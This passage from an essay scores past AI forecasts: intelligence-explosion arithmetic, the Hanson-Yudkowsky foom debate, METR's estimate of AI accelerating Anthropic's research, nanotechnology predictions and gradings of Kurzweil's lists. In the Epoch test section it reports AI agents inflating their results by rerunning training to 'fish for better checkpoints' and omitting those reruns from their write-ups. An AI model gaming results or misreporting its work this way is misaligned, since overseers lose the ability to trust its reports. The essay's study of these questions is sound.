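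Several of the predicted dates that have not yet passed look much more plausible than they did in 2015. That year, the AI researcher Richard Sutton gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2040, which was fairly bold. Two years earlier, Fallenstein and Mennen used the age of the field to estimate a median wait of about 60 years for even a clear sign that human-level AI was imminent. As of 2026, 2040 is a cautious estimate. Legg's 2028, Kurzweil's 2029 and Vinge's 2030 once seemed eccentric, but are now roughly in the middle of the range that well-informed people argue about.

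Bostrom's forecasts also look more plausible than they used to, but they will be hard to score. If superintelligence arrives by 2033, his 1998 case for it will look very good. His 2008 probability of less than 50% will not have been wrong either, because events with a probability below 50% often happen. But 45% would have been a much better forecast than 5%, and he didn't say which was closer to his view.

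Moravec's dates of 2040 and 2053 now look late for reasoning but more sensible for robots that can do everything a person can. The next date due is Legg's 2028. He gave it as the average of a range of possible dates, so if human-level AI arrived a few years later, that would not show he was badly wrong.

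## What was expected to follow human-level AI

Most of the forecasters expected human-level AI to be a brief stage. Once machines could do research, they would design better machines, which would design better ones still. The statistician I. J. Good had made this argument in 1965, and people now call the result an intelligence explosion. Vinge expected "an exponential runaway beyond any hope of control" and pointed to fiction by Greg Bear in which the major changes take hours. Others expected the changes to take years or decades. They also disagreed about whether one small team would get far ahead of the rest of the world or the whole economy would speed up together.

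### A series that adds up to four years

Yudkowsky's 1996 argument is the easiest to check because it is nearly all arithmetic. If AIs take over the research, each doubling of computing speed still needs two years of work, but every doubling halves the time in which they can do it:

2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

The total is finite because each doubling takes half the time left before the four-year mark. Two years remain after the first doubling, one year after the second, and six months after the third. Infinitely many doublings fit into the four years, so in theory speed becomes infinite. In a November 1996 message to the Extropians list, Yudkowsky added that the AIs wouldn't have to get smarter, because "recursive Moore's Law" would be enough.

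Hanson replied that computing power is not the same as smartness, and that Yudkowsky still had to show that computing power would double every two subjective years.

To quantify the second objection, suppose each doubling takes r times as much work as the one before. The total time is then 4/(2 − r) years if r is less than 2, and has no limit otherwise. Yudkowsky assumed that r is 1.

| Growth in work per doubling (r) | Years for the first four doublings | Time to infinite speed |
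|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 1, 0.5, 0.25 | 4 years |
| 1.5 | 2, 1.5, 1.1, 0.8 | 8 years |
| 2 | 2, 2, 2, 2 | Never |
| 3 | 2, 3, 4.5, 6.8 | Never |

The history of chips fits Yudkowsky's argument better than one might expect. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated in 2020 that doubling the number of transistors on a chip took about 18 times as much research effort as in the early 1970s. Over about twenty doublings, this means each doubling took only 15% more work than the last. With r at 1.15, the series still reaches infinity in less than five years.

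The assumption that only thinking takes time is false. Chip makers also have to build factories and test samples, and some of that work, such as waiting for concrete to set, takes just as long however fast the designers think. If every doubling needs at least six months of physical work, the time per doubling shrinks towards six months. Computing speed would then approach a fourfold gain every year, which is extraordinary, but it would never become infinite.

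Eugene Leitl, another subscriber to the list, denied that speed was still doubling every two years. He thought hardware was already close to saturation, with memory bandwidth hardly rising, and that further gains would eventually have to wait for nanotechnology. He was wrong about saturation, since the fastest supercomputers doubled in speed about every 13 months until 2013. But he was right to worry about memory, which now limits many AI chips.

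Yudkowsky later became more careful about the link between computers and chip research. In *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008), he considered what would happen if Intel's engineers had much older or much newer computers on their desks. He guessed that the doubling time might change from 18 months to 17 or 19, because the speed of their computers wasn't what held them back. But he was considering engineers with better tools, not researchers who themselves run on the chips, as in the 1996 series.

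Five years later, in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) recast the question as one about returns, meaning how much more capable an AI becomes for a given amount of thought spent on improving it. He proposed that each side write down the curve it expected, so that historical evidence could refute it. This improved on the 1996 message, which had assumed a favourable answer.

Chess offers some evidence on Hanson's other objection. A blog post from CITP, Princeton's technology policy centre, plots the strength of chess programs since the 1980s in Elo points, the standard chess rating. Strength rose nearly linearly for over thirty years, while computing power and the efficiency of the algorithms both grew exponentially. The post argues that exponential growth in an AI's inputs may produce only linear growth in its performance.

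This is a good warning against equating speed with intelligence, but the straight line is partly a result of the Elo scale. A player rated 100 points above an opponent wins about 64% of the time, or 1.8 games for each loss, and a player rated 400 points above wins ten for each loss. Each equal step in Elo therefore multiplies the odds of winning by the same amount, so the chess programs improved exponentially when measured in odds. Whether that counts as an explosion depends on what the extra ability is worth outside chess, which ratings don't measure.

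### Bostrom's more modest version

Bostrom also expected AIs to help build better AIs. He gave three other reasons to expect superintelligence soon after human-level AI, none of which requires an infinite series. Faster hardware would speed up the AIs even if nobody improved the software, new AIs could copy skills from old ones, and funding would rise because each improvement would be worth more.

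His hardware argument leads first to what he called weak superintelligence, a mind with roughly human abilities that runs much faster. At 18 months per doubling, five doublings would make the AI 32 times as fast in seven and a half years. Computing power per dollar has doubled only every two to two and a half years, so the same gain would take 10 to 12 years. Most of that growth has also come from chips doing more things at once, which makes it cheap to run 32 copies of an AI but not necessarily to make one copy think 32 times as fast.

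However, AI became faster than people earlier than he expected. No model is yet human-level, but a language model that produces 50 tokens a second already writes about twelve times as fast as a person talks. Copying also became possible earlier than he expected, since anyone with a model's weights can duplicate everything it has learned.

The funding claim has the strongest numerical support. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, adds up the revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini. The total grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing eightfold a year when he wrote in 2026. Revenue pays for computing, so this is a feedback loop that depends on customers rather than on AIs rewriting themselves.

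All three of Bostrom's mechanisms are therefore real, and all started before human-level AI, which makes it harder to say what "soon" should mean. He gave no number, so his claim about timing is still open and may stay hard to judge.

### Growth modes and mergers

Hanson, an economist, fitted a curve to estimates of world output over two million years in *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000) and found three periods of roughly steady growth. Output doubled about every 224,000 years among hunter-gatherers, every 909 years among farmers and, in his model, every 6.3 years under full industrialisation. The growth rate thus rose about 250-fold with the shift to farming and about 140-fold with the shift to industry.

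If a third jump were as large as those, the economy would double every nine to sixteen days. Hanson thought the pattern weakly suggested that such a jump might happen within the next century. He considered AI a plausible cause, but he didn't base his reasoning on any property of AI.

The evidence supports this forecast only weakly, because there are just two past jumps in growth to extrapolate from, and estimates of ancient output rest mostly on guesses about population. A doubling every two weeks would also multiply output 67-million-fold in one year, so it couldn't last long on one planet. The forecast is still unresolved, since world output continues to grow by about 3% a year, doubling about every 23 years, and AI hasn't visibly changed that.

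Kurzweil's curve was smoother than Hanson's. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, the mathematical appendix to his 2005 book, he assumed that knowledge grows at least in proportion to existing knowledge, which gives ordinary exponential growth. He then added a growing economy that spends more on computing each year, which makes the growth rate itself rise exponentially. This growth keeps getting steeper but never becomes infinite at a particular date, so his singularity isn't the mathematical kind that Yudkowsky described.

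He also expected people to keep up with machines, through "an intimate merger" between humans and the technology they created (quoted in *Coming soon (or not)*, a post on the physicist Richard Jones's blog). By 2045, he thought, progress would be too fast for anyone without enhancements to follow.

The merger of people and machines that Kurzweil predicted has hardly begun. Surgeons have put experimental brain implants into a small number of patients, mostly people with paralysis, who use them to move a cursor or to speak. The implants restore lost abilities but don't make anyone more intelligent. Meanwhile, the AI systems that can prove new theorems run in data centres. Kurzweil could argue that people who consult a chatbot all day have already merged with it, but that definition would also cover people who use a library. His predicted date hasn't arrived, but AI has advanced much faster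 than the technology for connecting it to brains, which doesn't favour his prediction.

### The 2008 debate

In late 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about what would follow human-level AI on a blog they shared. Their posts make up most of *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). "Foom" is a made-up word for the sound of an AI suddenly taking off.

Yudkowsky expected a small team in a basement to build an AI able to reprogram itself. When Hanson pressed him on how big the jump might be, he suggested that once the AI had developed nanotechnology, economic output could plausibly rise by twenty orders of magnitude in little more than a week. That is about 66 doublings, or one every two and a half hours. Hanson's growth mode, in which output doubles every two weeks, is more than a hundred times slower.

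*On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* picks out four of his main reasons:

- A person's genetic information takes up less than a gigabyte.
- The brain doesn't look very complicated next to a computer's operating system.
- Humans do science and chimpanzees don't, although their brains are built on nearly the same plan.
- Natural selection is a simple process, and it produced the human mind anyway.

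The essay finds these too weak to support such an extreme forecast. They were better evidence for one part of it, that the design of a mind could be short, than for the rest. The program that trains a language model is indeed short, far below a gigabyte. But a short program may need a vast amount of computing and data before it can do anything, and the size of the genome doesn't indicate how much. DeepSeek-V3's learned weights alone take up hundreds of gigabytes.

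Hanson thought of intelligence more as a large collection of knowledge and skills, built up by many people. Firms grow by making many small improvements and by buying or copying those of other firms, so no single firm has ever outgrown the rest of the world. He expected AI developers to grow the same way. He also spoke well of Cyc, a collection of facts entered by hand, which Bostrom had dismissed ten years earlier.

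The claims come apart when scored one by one.

| Claim | Made by | Record to December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A small team will do it | Yudkowsky | Contradicted so far |
| It will need little computing | Yudkowsky | Contradicted for training |
| A short, general design is enough | Yudkowsky | Largely supported |
| AI will have little effect before the jump | Yudkowsky | False |
| Content and capital matter most | Hanson | Supported |
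| People will have to enter or assemble the content | Hanson, on Cyc | Not how it happened |
| Many firms will advance together | Hanson | Partly supported |
| A self-improving AI will leap far ahead in days or weeks | Yudkowsky | Open |

The evidence on Hanson's last claim is mixed. Several companies sell models of similar ability, and for years they copied one another's best ideas. But only a handful of companies can afford the computing needed to build the leading models, and they now keep much of their research secret. Four or five giant laboratories are closer to the economy Hanson described than to a small project working alone in a basement, but not very close to either.

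Neither Yudkowsky nor Hanson thinks he lost their debate. Yudkowsky's favourite later evidence was AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 Go program with a fairly simple design. It saw no human games, and after three days of playing against itself it surpassed the version that had beaten a world champion. He took this as a sign that a good general method can quickly make accumulated human knowledge unnecessary. Hanson replied that a program for one board game is little evidence of how much content a general mind needs. The language models that followed supported both of them a little, since they use one general method for everything, as Yudkowsky would have hoped, but learn from an enormous stock of human writing, as Hanson would.

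*On Deference* judges that the past decade fits Hanson better, which is clearly right for computing and data. It's less clear for the claim that mattered most to Yudkowsky, because that claim was about what happens after an AI can do AI research by itself. No AI could do that when the essay appeared in 2022. By 2026, outsiders had started to measure how close AI was getting.

### Is AI speeding up AI research?

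The best evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. From August to October 2026, a small METR team examined how much Anthropic's own models were speeding up Anthropic's research. The team had access to internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees over eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment.

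The main published measure is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Overall, the team judged that progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled in pace, though it wouldn't have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3.

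*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that that estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when the data include other companies' models. METR suggests the drop may have occurred because older scores understated what Anthropic's models could do, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

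A faster pace also doesn't prove that AI caused the speed-up. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) had already found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures that April, and attributed it to reasoning models, which people invented. METR thinks that causes other than AI probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025 too, but it tentatively credits AI with about 80% of the current acceleration. On a simple reading, Anthropic would be moving at about 1.2 times the old pace without AI's help.

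Outsiders can't check this last step. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR's team found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. The redactions slightly support Yudkowsky's side of the 2008 debate, since a lab that hides what it learns can more easily get ahead of others.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone are still consistent with a single jump in the spring of 2026 and an unchanged pace otherwise, but the unreleased models make that interpretation hard to defend. He also reports that METR's staff hadn't expected the result. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

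#### From faster models to faster researchers

If progress has doubled, the researchers must have sped up by much more than that. Cotra (2026) explains the reasoning step by step in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She now works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

1. Capabilities grow through more training compute and through better algorithms. If algorithms normally supply half to two-thirds of the growth and compute doesn't speed up, they must improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast for the total to double. Cotra allows for 2 to 3 times.
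2. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress grows with the square root of labour. Getting 2 to 3 times as much from the same computers therefore takes 4 to 9 times the labour.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes more labour still. Cotra settles on about ten times, with wide uncertainty.

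Anthropic's employees estimate their own speed-up at about twelve times, which fits surprisingly well. But people are bad at judging this. In a 2025 METR experiment, experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. The tools are far better now, but there's no reason to think people have become better at judging their own speed.

Cotra's third step again depends on r, because an explosion requires AI's help to grow faster than new ideas get harder to find. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, though Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Cotra writes that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

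METR's result allows a rough test of the pattern in the 1996 series, although benchmark scores aren't computing speed. Anthropic made about two years' worth of progress, at the old pace, in the year to October 2026. For the halving to continue, the next two years' worth would have to take six months, ending around April 2027. One halving fits Yudkowsky's model, but a single, lasting improvement in tools would produce the same pattern.

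#### Code and tasks

Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, uses this figure to argue that, under every standard economic model he tried, coding agents alone must have made researchers more than twice as productive. His argument assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be, and some of his colleagues disagree with the conclusion.

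A commenter on Kwa's post reports that their team now tests many more ideas in code than before but finds good ones about as often. If the extra code mostly goes into weaker ideas, writing eight times as much code would produce much less than eight times as much research.

Anthropic's other measure is how much of its AI research Claude leads. The company introduced it in September 2026 in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The Chinese technology site IT之家 describes the method in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into 542 categories. Claude then investigated how employees did each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated how automated it was.

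In August, Claude led 26% of the work, up from under 1% in February. Leading meant doing most of a task from a general instruction while people supervised. Claude led or collaborated on more than 90% of the work, and did none of it with full autonomy. These figures come from a model rating its own usefulness, which is not ideal, but a steady bias wouldn't produce such a steep rise.

#### A test of invention

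Epoch AI ran a harder test, described in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026). Two AI agents, one running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the other Anthropic's Fable 5, had to invent a new training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. The human method lets a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. Each agent got 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access.

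Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous count, but it made training much slower. It achieved 15% when the methods were given equal running time and gains made by breaking the rules were excluded. It also seems to be copied from older techniques. Fable 5's method produced no useful improvement.

Both agents then made their results look better than they were. They repeated nearly identical training runs until random variation gave them a good score, and Fable 5 described its own reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Sol's write-up left the reruns out. A person who relied on such an agent would have to check everything, which would cancel much of the time saved.

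Two newer models had probably read the human paper during training, but they still couldn't fully match it. GPT-6 Astra did best, by rebuilding part of the published method without mentioning its source. So the models have trouble carrying out good ideas as well as coming up with them.

This is only one task, and the leading models are already newer than the ones that took the test blind. Still, the result counts against the idea that an AI in late 2026 could build a much better successor on its own. It doesn't contradict METR's findings, because an AI can save researchers a great deal of time on code, experiments and analysis while they supply the ideas and catch the mistakes.

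Together, the measurements best fit Bostrom's feedback loop, because AIs are helping to build better AIs and that help is growing. They also give the 1996 series its first data point. The lower figure of 1.4 for the whole industry gives some support to Hanson's forecast of many firms advancing together. The measurements don't support his growth mode, because the speed-up is happening inside laboratories and hasn't reached the economy as a whole.

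Anthropic's safety threshold for this is a pace of progress twice the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's models had already passed an early-warning threshold in July. In early November 2026, Anthropic wrote in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the main threshold, and Cotra read METR's findings as a sign that Anthropic had already met it.

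### Nanotechnology, the other race

Several of these forecasters also expected molecular nanotechnology, which the engineer Eric Drexler described in the 1980s as machines that build objects by placing molecules exactly where they're wanted. Such machines might make almost anything, including copies of themselves and extremely powerful weapons.

In a text he last updated in 1999, Yudkowsky guessed that nanotechnology would arrive "no later than 2010". He believed Drexler's rough estimate at the time was 2013. He also recalled a graph of the smallest things people could manipulate. It reached the scale of atoms around 2035, but he thought recent progress had made it obsolete.

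He reasoned that the tools already existed. Laboratories could make any DNA sequence, and therefore almost any protein, and fine probes could place single atoms. Someone with 100 kilobytes of information from the future, he wrote, could specify a protein that would build a device that led to nanotechnology overnight. This may be true, but the main difficulty was obtaining that information.

Boys Who Cried AI, an online archive of failed predictions, quotes him from the same year giving a probability of more than 70% that nanotechnology would arrive between 2003 and 2015. He expected it to kill everyone by default, and he thought the only good outcome was for superintelligence to come first and prevent the misuse of nanotechnology. In 1999, his best guess was that AI would arrive in 2020 and that a nanotechnological war would happen before 2015. By those dates, AI would come too late unless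 someone sped up its development. *On Deference* describes this fear as a substantial part of the case for founding the Singularity Institute.

In 2005 Bostrom noted that nanotechnology was getting more money and attention, and he thought that once mature it could make it possible to scan a brain and copy it into a computer. Funding did rise, but most of it went to new materials, coatings, drugs and electronics, which researchers also call nanotechnology, and very little went to the machines Drexler had proposed.

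Nobody has built a general-purpose molecular factory. IBM researchers spelled out their company's name with 35 xenon atoms in 1989, but placing atoms one by one is still a slow laboratory technique. Since 2006, biochemists have folded strands of DNA into complicated shapes. In 2013 a group in Manchester made an artificial molecule that picks up three amino acids in order and joins them, but it took many hours, while a ribosome in a living cell joins more than three in a second. Part of the difficulty is that molecules at room temperature jostle and stick to one another, which suits the floppy machinery of cells much better than rigid gears and arms.

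Yudkowsky's date is therefore at least 16 years too early, and the one he attributed to Drexler at least 13. Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 4* gave a later date, though the institute exists to promote the field. It estimated that a large, well-funded effort might produce limited laboratory prototypes of nanomachinery in a decade, but it expected no such effort and so forecast 2030 or even 2040, which cannot yet be checked.

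AI came well before nanotechnology, as Yudkowsky had wanted, though his institute's software played no part in this. The two technologies also turned out to be less like rivals than he had supposed. Predicting how a protein will fold was one of the main obstacles on his proposed route to nanotechnology, and in 2020 DeepMind's AI system AlphaFold largely solved it for single proteins. By the 2008 debate, Yudkowsky had changed his scenario so that AI came first and invented the nanotechnology, and his predicted gain of twenty orders of magnitude in a week depended on that nanotechnology.

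## Kurzweil's lists for 2009 and 2019, and their graders

A forecaster who names a single date may be right or wrong by luck. Calculating a hit rate, the share of predictions that came true by their date, takes many predictions, and only Kurzweil in this circle made enough. *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) describes life in 2009 in one chapter and life in 2019 in another, both in the present tense. Volunteers have graded 277 statements from the two chapters.

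Few of the statements are about superintelligence. The lists cover laptops, schools, medicine, war and art, so they mostly test whether someone who expects computing to improve exponentially can also predict how people will use it.

Kurzweil first rated his predictions for 2009 as 94% correct, and later as 86%. Two groups of volunteers rated his predictions for that year as 42% and 30% correct. His predictions for 2019 scored about 24%. Luu, who graded a different list, gave him 7%. Much of this spread comes from differences in the grading rules.

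### Kurzweil's own count

In January 2010 the blogger Michael Anissimov suggested that seven of the predictions for 2009 looked wrong. Kurzweil replied that he had made 108 of them in the book and that singling out seven was unfair. By his count, which IEEE Spectrum printed, 89 were entirely correct and 13 were "essentially correct", or 102 in total (94%).

By October, Kurzweil was counting 147 predictions for 2009 in the same book. He rated 115 entirely correct, 12 essentially correct, 17 partly correct and 3 wrong. The first two groups made up 127 of the 147, or 86%. His score had fallen eight percentage points in nine months, even though 2009 was already over. The longer list had 26 more correct predictions, but also 14 more that were only partly correct.

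Kurzweil called a prediction "essentially correct" if he expected it to come true within a few years. He argued that he had specified decades, not years, and that his critics thought he was wrong by decades or centuries. He reasoned the same way about his bet with Kapor. If a computer passed the Turing test in 2033 instead of 2029, he would lose the money, but he thought his vision of the future would still be essentially correct.

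This is reasonable for judging who understood the general direction, but less reasonable for Kurzweil, who says in the same document that he took up forecasting because most inventions fail through bad timing.

Kurzweil also interpreted his own predictions generously. He had predicted that three-dimensional chips would be in common use by 2009, and he denied that this prediction was false. His evidence included a forecast that chips using one of the main stacking methods would make up 6% of the semiconductor market by 2015.

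He was right about selection, though. Anyone can find seven failures or seven successes in a long list of predictions, so a fair assessment has to grade all of them.

### The volunteers' verdict on 2009

Stuart Armstrong, who was lead author on the 2014 paper on famous AI predictions, organised a grading of the whole list and published it as *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013). He split the chapter into 172 statements and recruited volunteers through the discussion site LessWrong and a Reddit forum about the future. Eighteen people signed up and nine did the work. They marked each statement from 1 to 5, with 1 for true, 2 for weakly true, 3 for undecided, 4 for weakly false and 5 for false.

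Armstrong gave Kurzweil two extra years, so a statement counted if it was true by 2011. But graders weren't supposed to resolve ambiguous wording in his favour. They had to ask what a reader in 1999 would have understood, and whether believing the prediction would have helped that reader. Armstrong also told them not to mark Kurzweil down for predictions that seemed obvious, since much that looks obvious now wasn't in 1999.

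The nine volunteers made 531 judgements, rating predictions true or weakly true in 42% of them and false or weakly false in 46%. The rest were undecided.

A second group, on a volunteering site called Youtopia, graded more harshly, judging 30% true or weakly true and 57% false or weakly false. These graders had nearly the same instructions, but they could choose which statements to judge, and most statements got only one opinion. Nobody knows whether that explains the difference, but the gap suggests that changing the graders can move the score by more than ten points.

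The data are also limited because two volunteers supplied more than half of the 531 judgements. One graded all 172 statements and the other graded about two-thirds of them. Luu points out that nobody else graded even half the list. But when Armstrong weighted each volunteer equally, the result hardly changed.

### The volunteers' verdict on 2019

Armstrong repeated the exercise in 2020 with the chapter on 2019, which he split into 105 statements. Thirty-four people returned grades, 24 of them for the whole list. Of their 3,078 judgements, about half were "false", 15% "weakly false", 12% "weakly true" and 12% "true".

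The fall from 42% to 24% is partly to be expected, since the 2019 predictions looked twenty years ahead instead of ten. But the instructions in *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019* also told graders to judge the world as it was in 2019, ignoring the effects of COVID-19, without the two extra years allowed for the 2009 list. Nobody has regraded the 2009 list without the extra time, so it's hard to say how much of the drop came from the change in rules.

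The graders agreed moderately well. Armstrong measured their disagreement on each statement by the standard deviation of their marks, which would be 0 if everyone gave the same mark, 1.4 if equal numbers chose each of the five marks, and 2 if half said "true" and half said "false". The average across the 105 statements was 0.97, and the highest was 1.7.

#### Where the failures fall

Here are some of the statements with published scores, sorted by type. A mean of 1 is true and 5 is false.

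| Type | Statement for 2019 | Graders' marks |
|---|---|---|
| Society | An underclass is still an issue | Mean 1.3, the best on the list |
| Society | Encryption is nearly unbreakable, but databases record almost everything people do | Mean 1.4 |
| Medicine | Cochlear implants are very effective and widely used | Mean about 2.5, with "true" the commonest mark |
| Hardware | Electronic devices have fully replaced spinning disks | Strong disagreement, 1.6 |
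| Virtual reality | Phone calls routinely include projected 3-D images | All "false" |
| Virtual reality | A projected person can pass for one who is physically present | All "false" |
| Virtual reality | Fully convincing touch over the whole body is widely available | All "false" |
| Virtual reality | People commonly use it for medical examinations and sex | All "false" |
| Virtual reality | People often prefer it even when their partner is nearby | All "false" |

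These five virtual reality statements were the only ones on which every grader gave the same mark. Most of them depend on a machine that can imitate touch all over the body, which nobody had built, so they are closer to one mistake than five. Headsets were on sale in 2019, but they mainly handled sight and sound.

Kurzweil's predictions about hardware and medicine also did badly. The $1,000 computer fell far short of his forecast, and nanotube circuits stayed in the laboratory. He expected life expectancy to exceed 100 years, but the US figure was 78.9, according to *Kurzweil's Bad Predictions About 2019* (2019). His prediction about cochlear implants did better because the devices already existed in 1999 and only had to become more widely used.

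Kurzweil's software predictions held up better than his hardware predictions. A commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil*, writing as the 2019 list came due, noted that good speech recognition and translation apps for ordinary conversation had only become available in the previous few years. The commenter doubted that anyone could have predicted them in 1999 just by extrapolating from existing methods. Kurzweil also expected neural networks to be widely used by 2019, an idea many AI researchers would have dismissed in 1999.

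The two best-rated statements are predictions that a social problem will persist, and neither relied on an exponential trend. Armstrong defended the one about the underclass because many people in 1999 expected utopian changes, and he thought the one about privacy was clearly a good prediction, though both may sound trivial.

The types overlap, and much of the pattern concerns how widely people would use something. Kurzweil repeatedly wrote "routinely", "most" and "the majority". Predictions worded that way can fail even when the invention arrives on time, because it costs too much or people don't like it.

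### One sentence, five scores

One sentence from the 2009 chapter shows how much a prediction's grade depends on the grading rules. Kurzweil wrote that personal computers would come in a wide range of sizes and shapes and would commonly be embedded in clothing and jewellery such as wristwatches, rings and earrings. IEEE Spectrum found the first half plainly true and the second half doubtful. In 2009 few people wore computers in watches or earrings.

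| Grading rule | Score |
|---|---|
| The whole sentence must be true | 0 of 1 |
| Five statements: sizes, clothing, watches, rings, earrings | 1 of 5 |
| Two statements, split in the middle | 1 of 2 |
| One statement, where "weakly true" counts as a success | 1 of 1 |
| Kurzweil's reading | 1 of 1 |

So graders can give the same sentence 0%, 20%, 50% or 100% while agreeing about what people were wearing. The disagreement over Kurzweil's own mark is about the word "embedded". He counted phones that people carried in their pockets, and illustrated the point with a jacket that had 18 pockets for gadgets.

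Kurzweil also predicted that people would typically have at least a dozen networked computers on and around their bodies. He marked this essentially correct, but he included the printer on the desk and argued that a chip with several processor cores is several computers, a method by which a single modern laptop might satisfy the prediction.

Splitting a prediction into separate statements can also help a forecaster who was wrong. Kurzweil predicted intelligent roads for long-distance travel and mostly conventional local roads. Armstrong's list treated these as two statements. One volunteer commented that they had marked the first false and the second true, though the second seemed only trivially true, so Kurzweil got half the points even though the bold part of his forecast failed.

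Splitting the virtual reality predictions had the opposite effect. One wrong assumption about touch made several of his statements wrong, and he would have scored better if he had written less about it. The 105 statements are therefore not independent tests.

Armstrong had found more than half of Kurzweil's predictions true. A reader who regraded some of them, counting a prediction as correct only if every part was basically right, put the score at 10 to 20%. The reader added that grading sentence by sentence would have raised the score.

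Vague wording also made the marks vary. The most common mark for the cochlear implant statement was "true", but many graders chose 4 or 5, even though the number of implants is a matter of record. The graders evidently had different ideas of "very effective" and "widely used", or didn't look up the numbers.

### Luu's 7% and the argument with Karnofsky

Peter Diamandis, who founded Singularity University with Kurzweil, repeated the 86% figure in an article that linked to Wikipedia's list of Kurzweil's predictions. Luu graded that list, as it stood when the article appeared, and got 7%.

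This doesn't directly refute the 86%, because the Wikipedia list is a different set of predictions, drawn from several books. Luu also graded very strictly. He counted near misses as misses and left out statements that were too vague to judge or said only that something might happen. None of the people he scored from Wikipedia's list of futurists got above 10%, so the 7% reflects Luu's strict grading as well as Kurzweil's poor forecasting.

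Karnofsky, in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, was milder. He read Armstrong's two gradings in 2022 and placed Kurzweil between "mediocre" and "fine", too aggressive overall but with some notable hits. He found about as many favourable as unfavourable marks for 2009, but almost three times as many unfavourable ones for 2019. His article mainly defended long-range forecasting, based on a study of three science fiction writers.

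Luu objected that Karnofsky had counted "weakly true" as a success, although a statement that is only weakly true is, taken literally, false. Luu also objected that Karnofsky had treated a share of judgements as a share of predictions. If 12% of all marks are "true", it doesn't follow that 12% of the predictions were true, because those marks may be spread over many statements. Luu instead averaged the marks for each statement and rounded to the nearest point on the scale. By this method, 3 of the 105 statements were "true" and 32 were "false".

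*Dan Luu on Futurist Predictions*, a reply from September 2022, accepts the complaint about counting marks but shows that Luu's alternative is one of several. It drops nine graders who had skipped many statements, then recounts the data in four ways.

| Condition for calling a statement true | Statements out of 105 |
|---|---|
| Mean mark below 1.5 | 3 |
| Mean mark below 2 | 8 |
| Median mark of 1 | 6 |
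| Commonest mark of 1 | 14 |

A mean below 1.5 is a demanding standard, because 1 is the lowest mark and errors can only raise the average. If nine graders say "true" and one misreads the statement and says "false", the mean is 1.4. If two of the ten make that mistake, it's 1.8, and the statement no longer counts. The reply's author preferred not to rely on any of these totals, but looked at the 14 statements for which "true" was the most common mark and thought eight were actually true, five or six of them non-trivial.

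The reply also objects to treating every late prediction as simply false. A 1960 forecast of an unlikely event in 2010 would be technically wrong if the event happened in 2011, but it would be much better than a forecast that never came true.

Luu is right that a percentage of the graders' marks isn't a percentage of the predictions. His other objection, that skipped statements make the 2019 totals meaningless, is weaker. The 34 graders made 3,078 of a possible 3,570 judgements, so only 14% are missing, and Luu's own count of true statements is three with or without the nine graders whose responses were patchy. The objection is much stronger for the 2009 data.

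The 2019 list does poorly by either method of counting. Marks of flatly false outnumber marks of flatly true by about four to one, and by Luu's averages the ratio is more than ten to one. "Mediocre" seems fair for the 2009 list and slightly too generous for the 2019 one.

It's still hard to say how bad that is, because nobody knows what a sensible person would have scored. Armstrong wrote in 2013 that even 30% was far better than chance, since the predictions were so specific. When a commenter asked how he had calculated chance, he said it was a subjective impression and that there was no decent way to establish a base rate. It would be better to compare Kurzweil's predictions with what other informed people expected in 1999, but most of them didn't write down a hundred dated predictions. Armstrong suspects they would have done much worse.

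### Was he right but ten years early?

Kurzweil's defenders often say that his predictions are right except for their dates. His label "essentially correct" is a mild form of this argument. In 2020 some readers of Armstrong's results suggested a ten-year delay, which would make most of the 2019 list true by 2029. Others thought everything might be taking twice as long as Kurzweil expected, which would move that date to 2039. One commenter gave the ten-year delay a 15% chance and the doubled timeline a 25% chance.

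Seven of the ten years have passed, so a partial test is possible. The timeline at the end of the book summarises 2019 in a short list, which a commenter copied out in *Reinvent Yourself* (2016), a discussion on the website MetaFilter. The sample is the first ten items left on that list after removing the $1,000 computer and anything already true as written in 2019. If the failed predictions were going to come true at an even pace between 2020 and 2029, about seven of the ten should be true by December 2026.

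| Prediction for 2019 | Does the technology exist in 2026? | True as written in 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Computers are mostly invisible, inside walls, furniture, clothes, jewellery and bodies | Yes | Partly |
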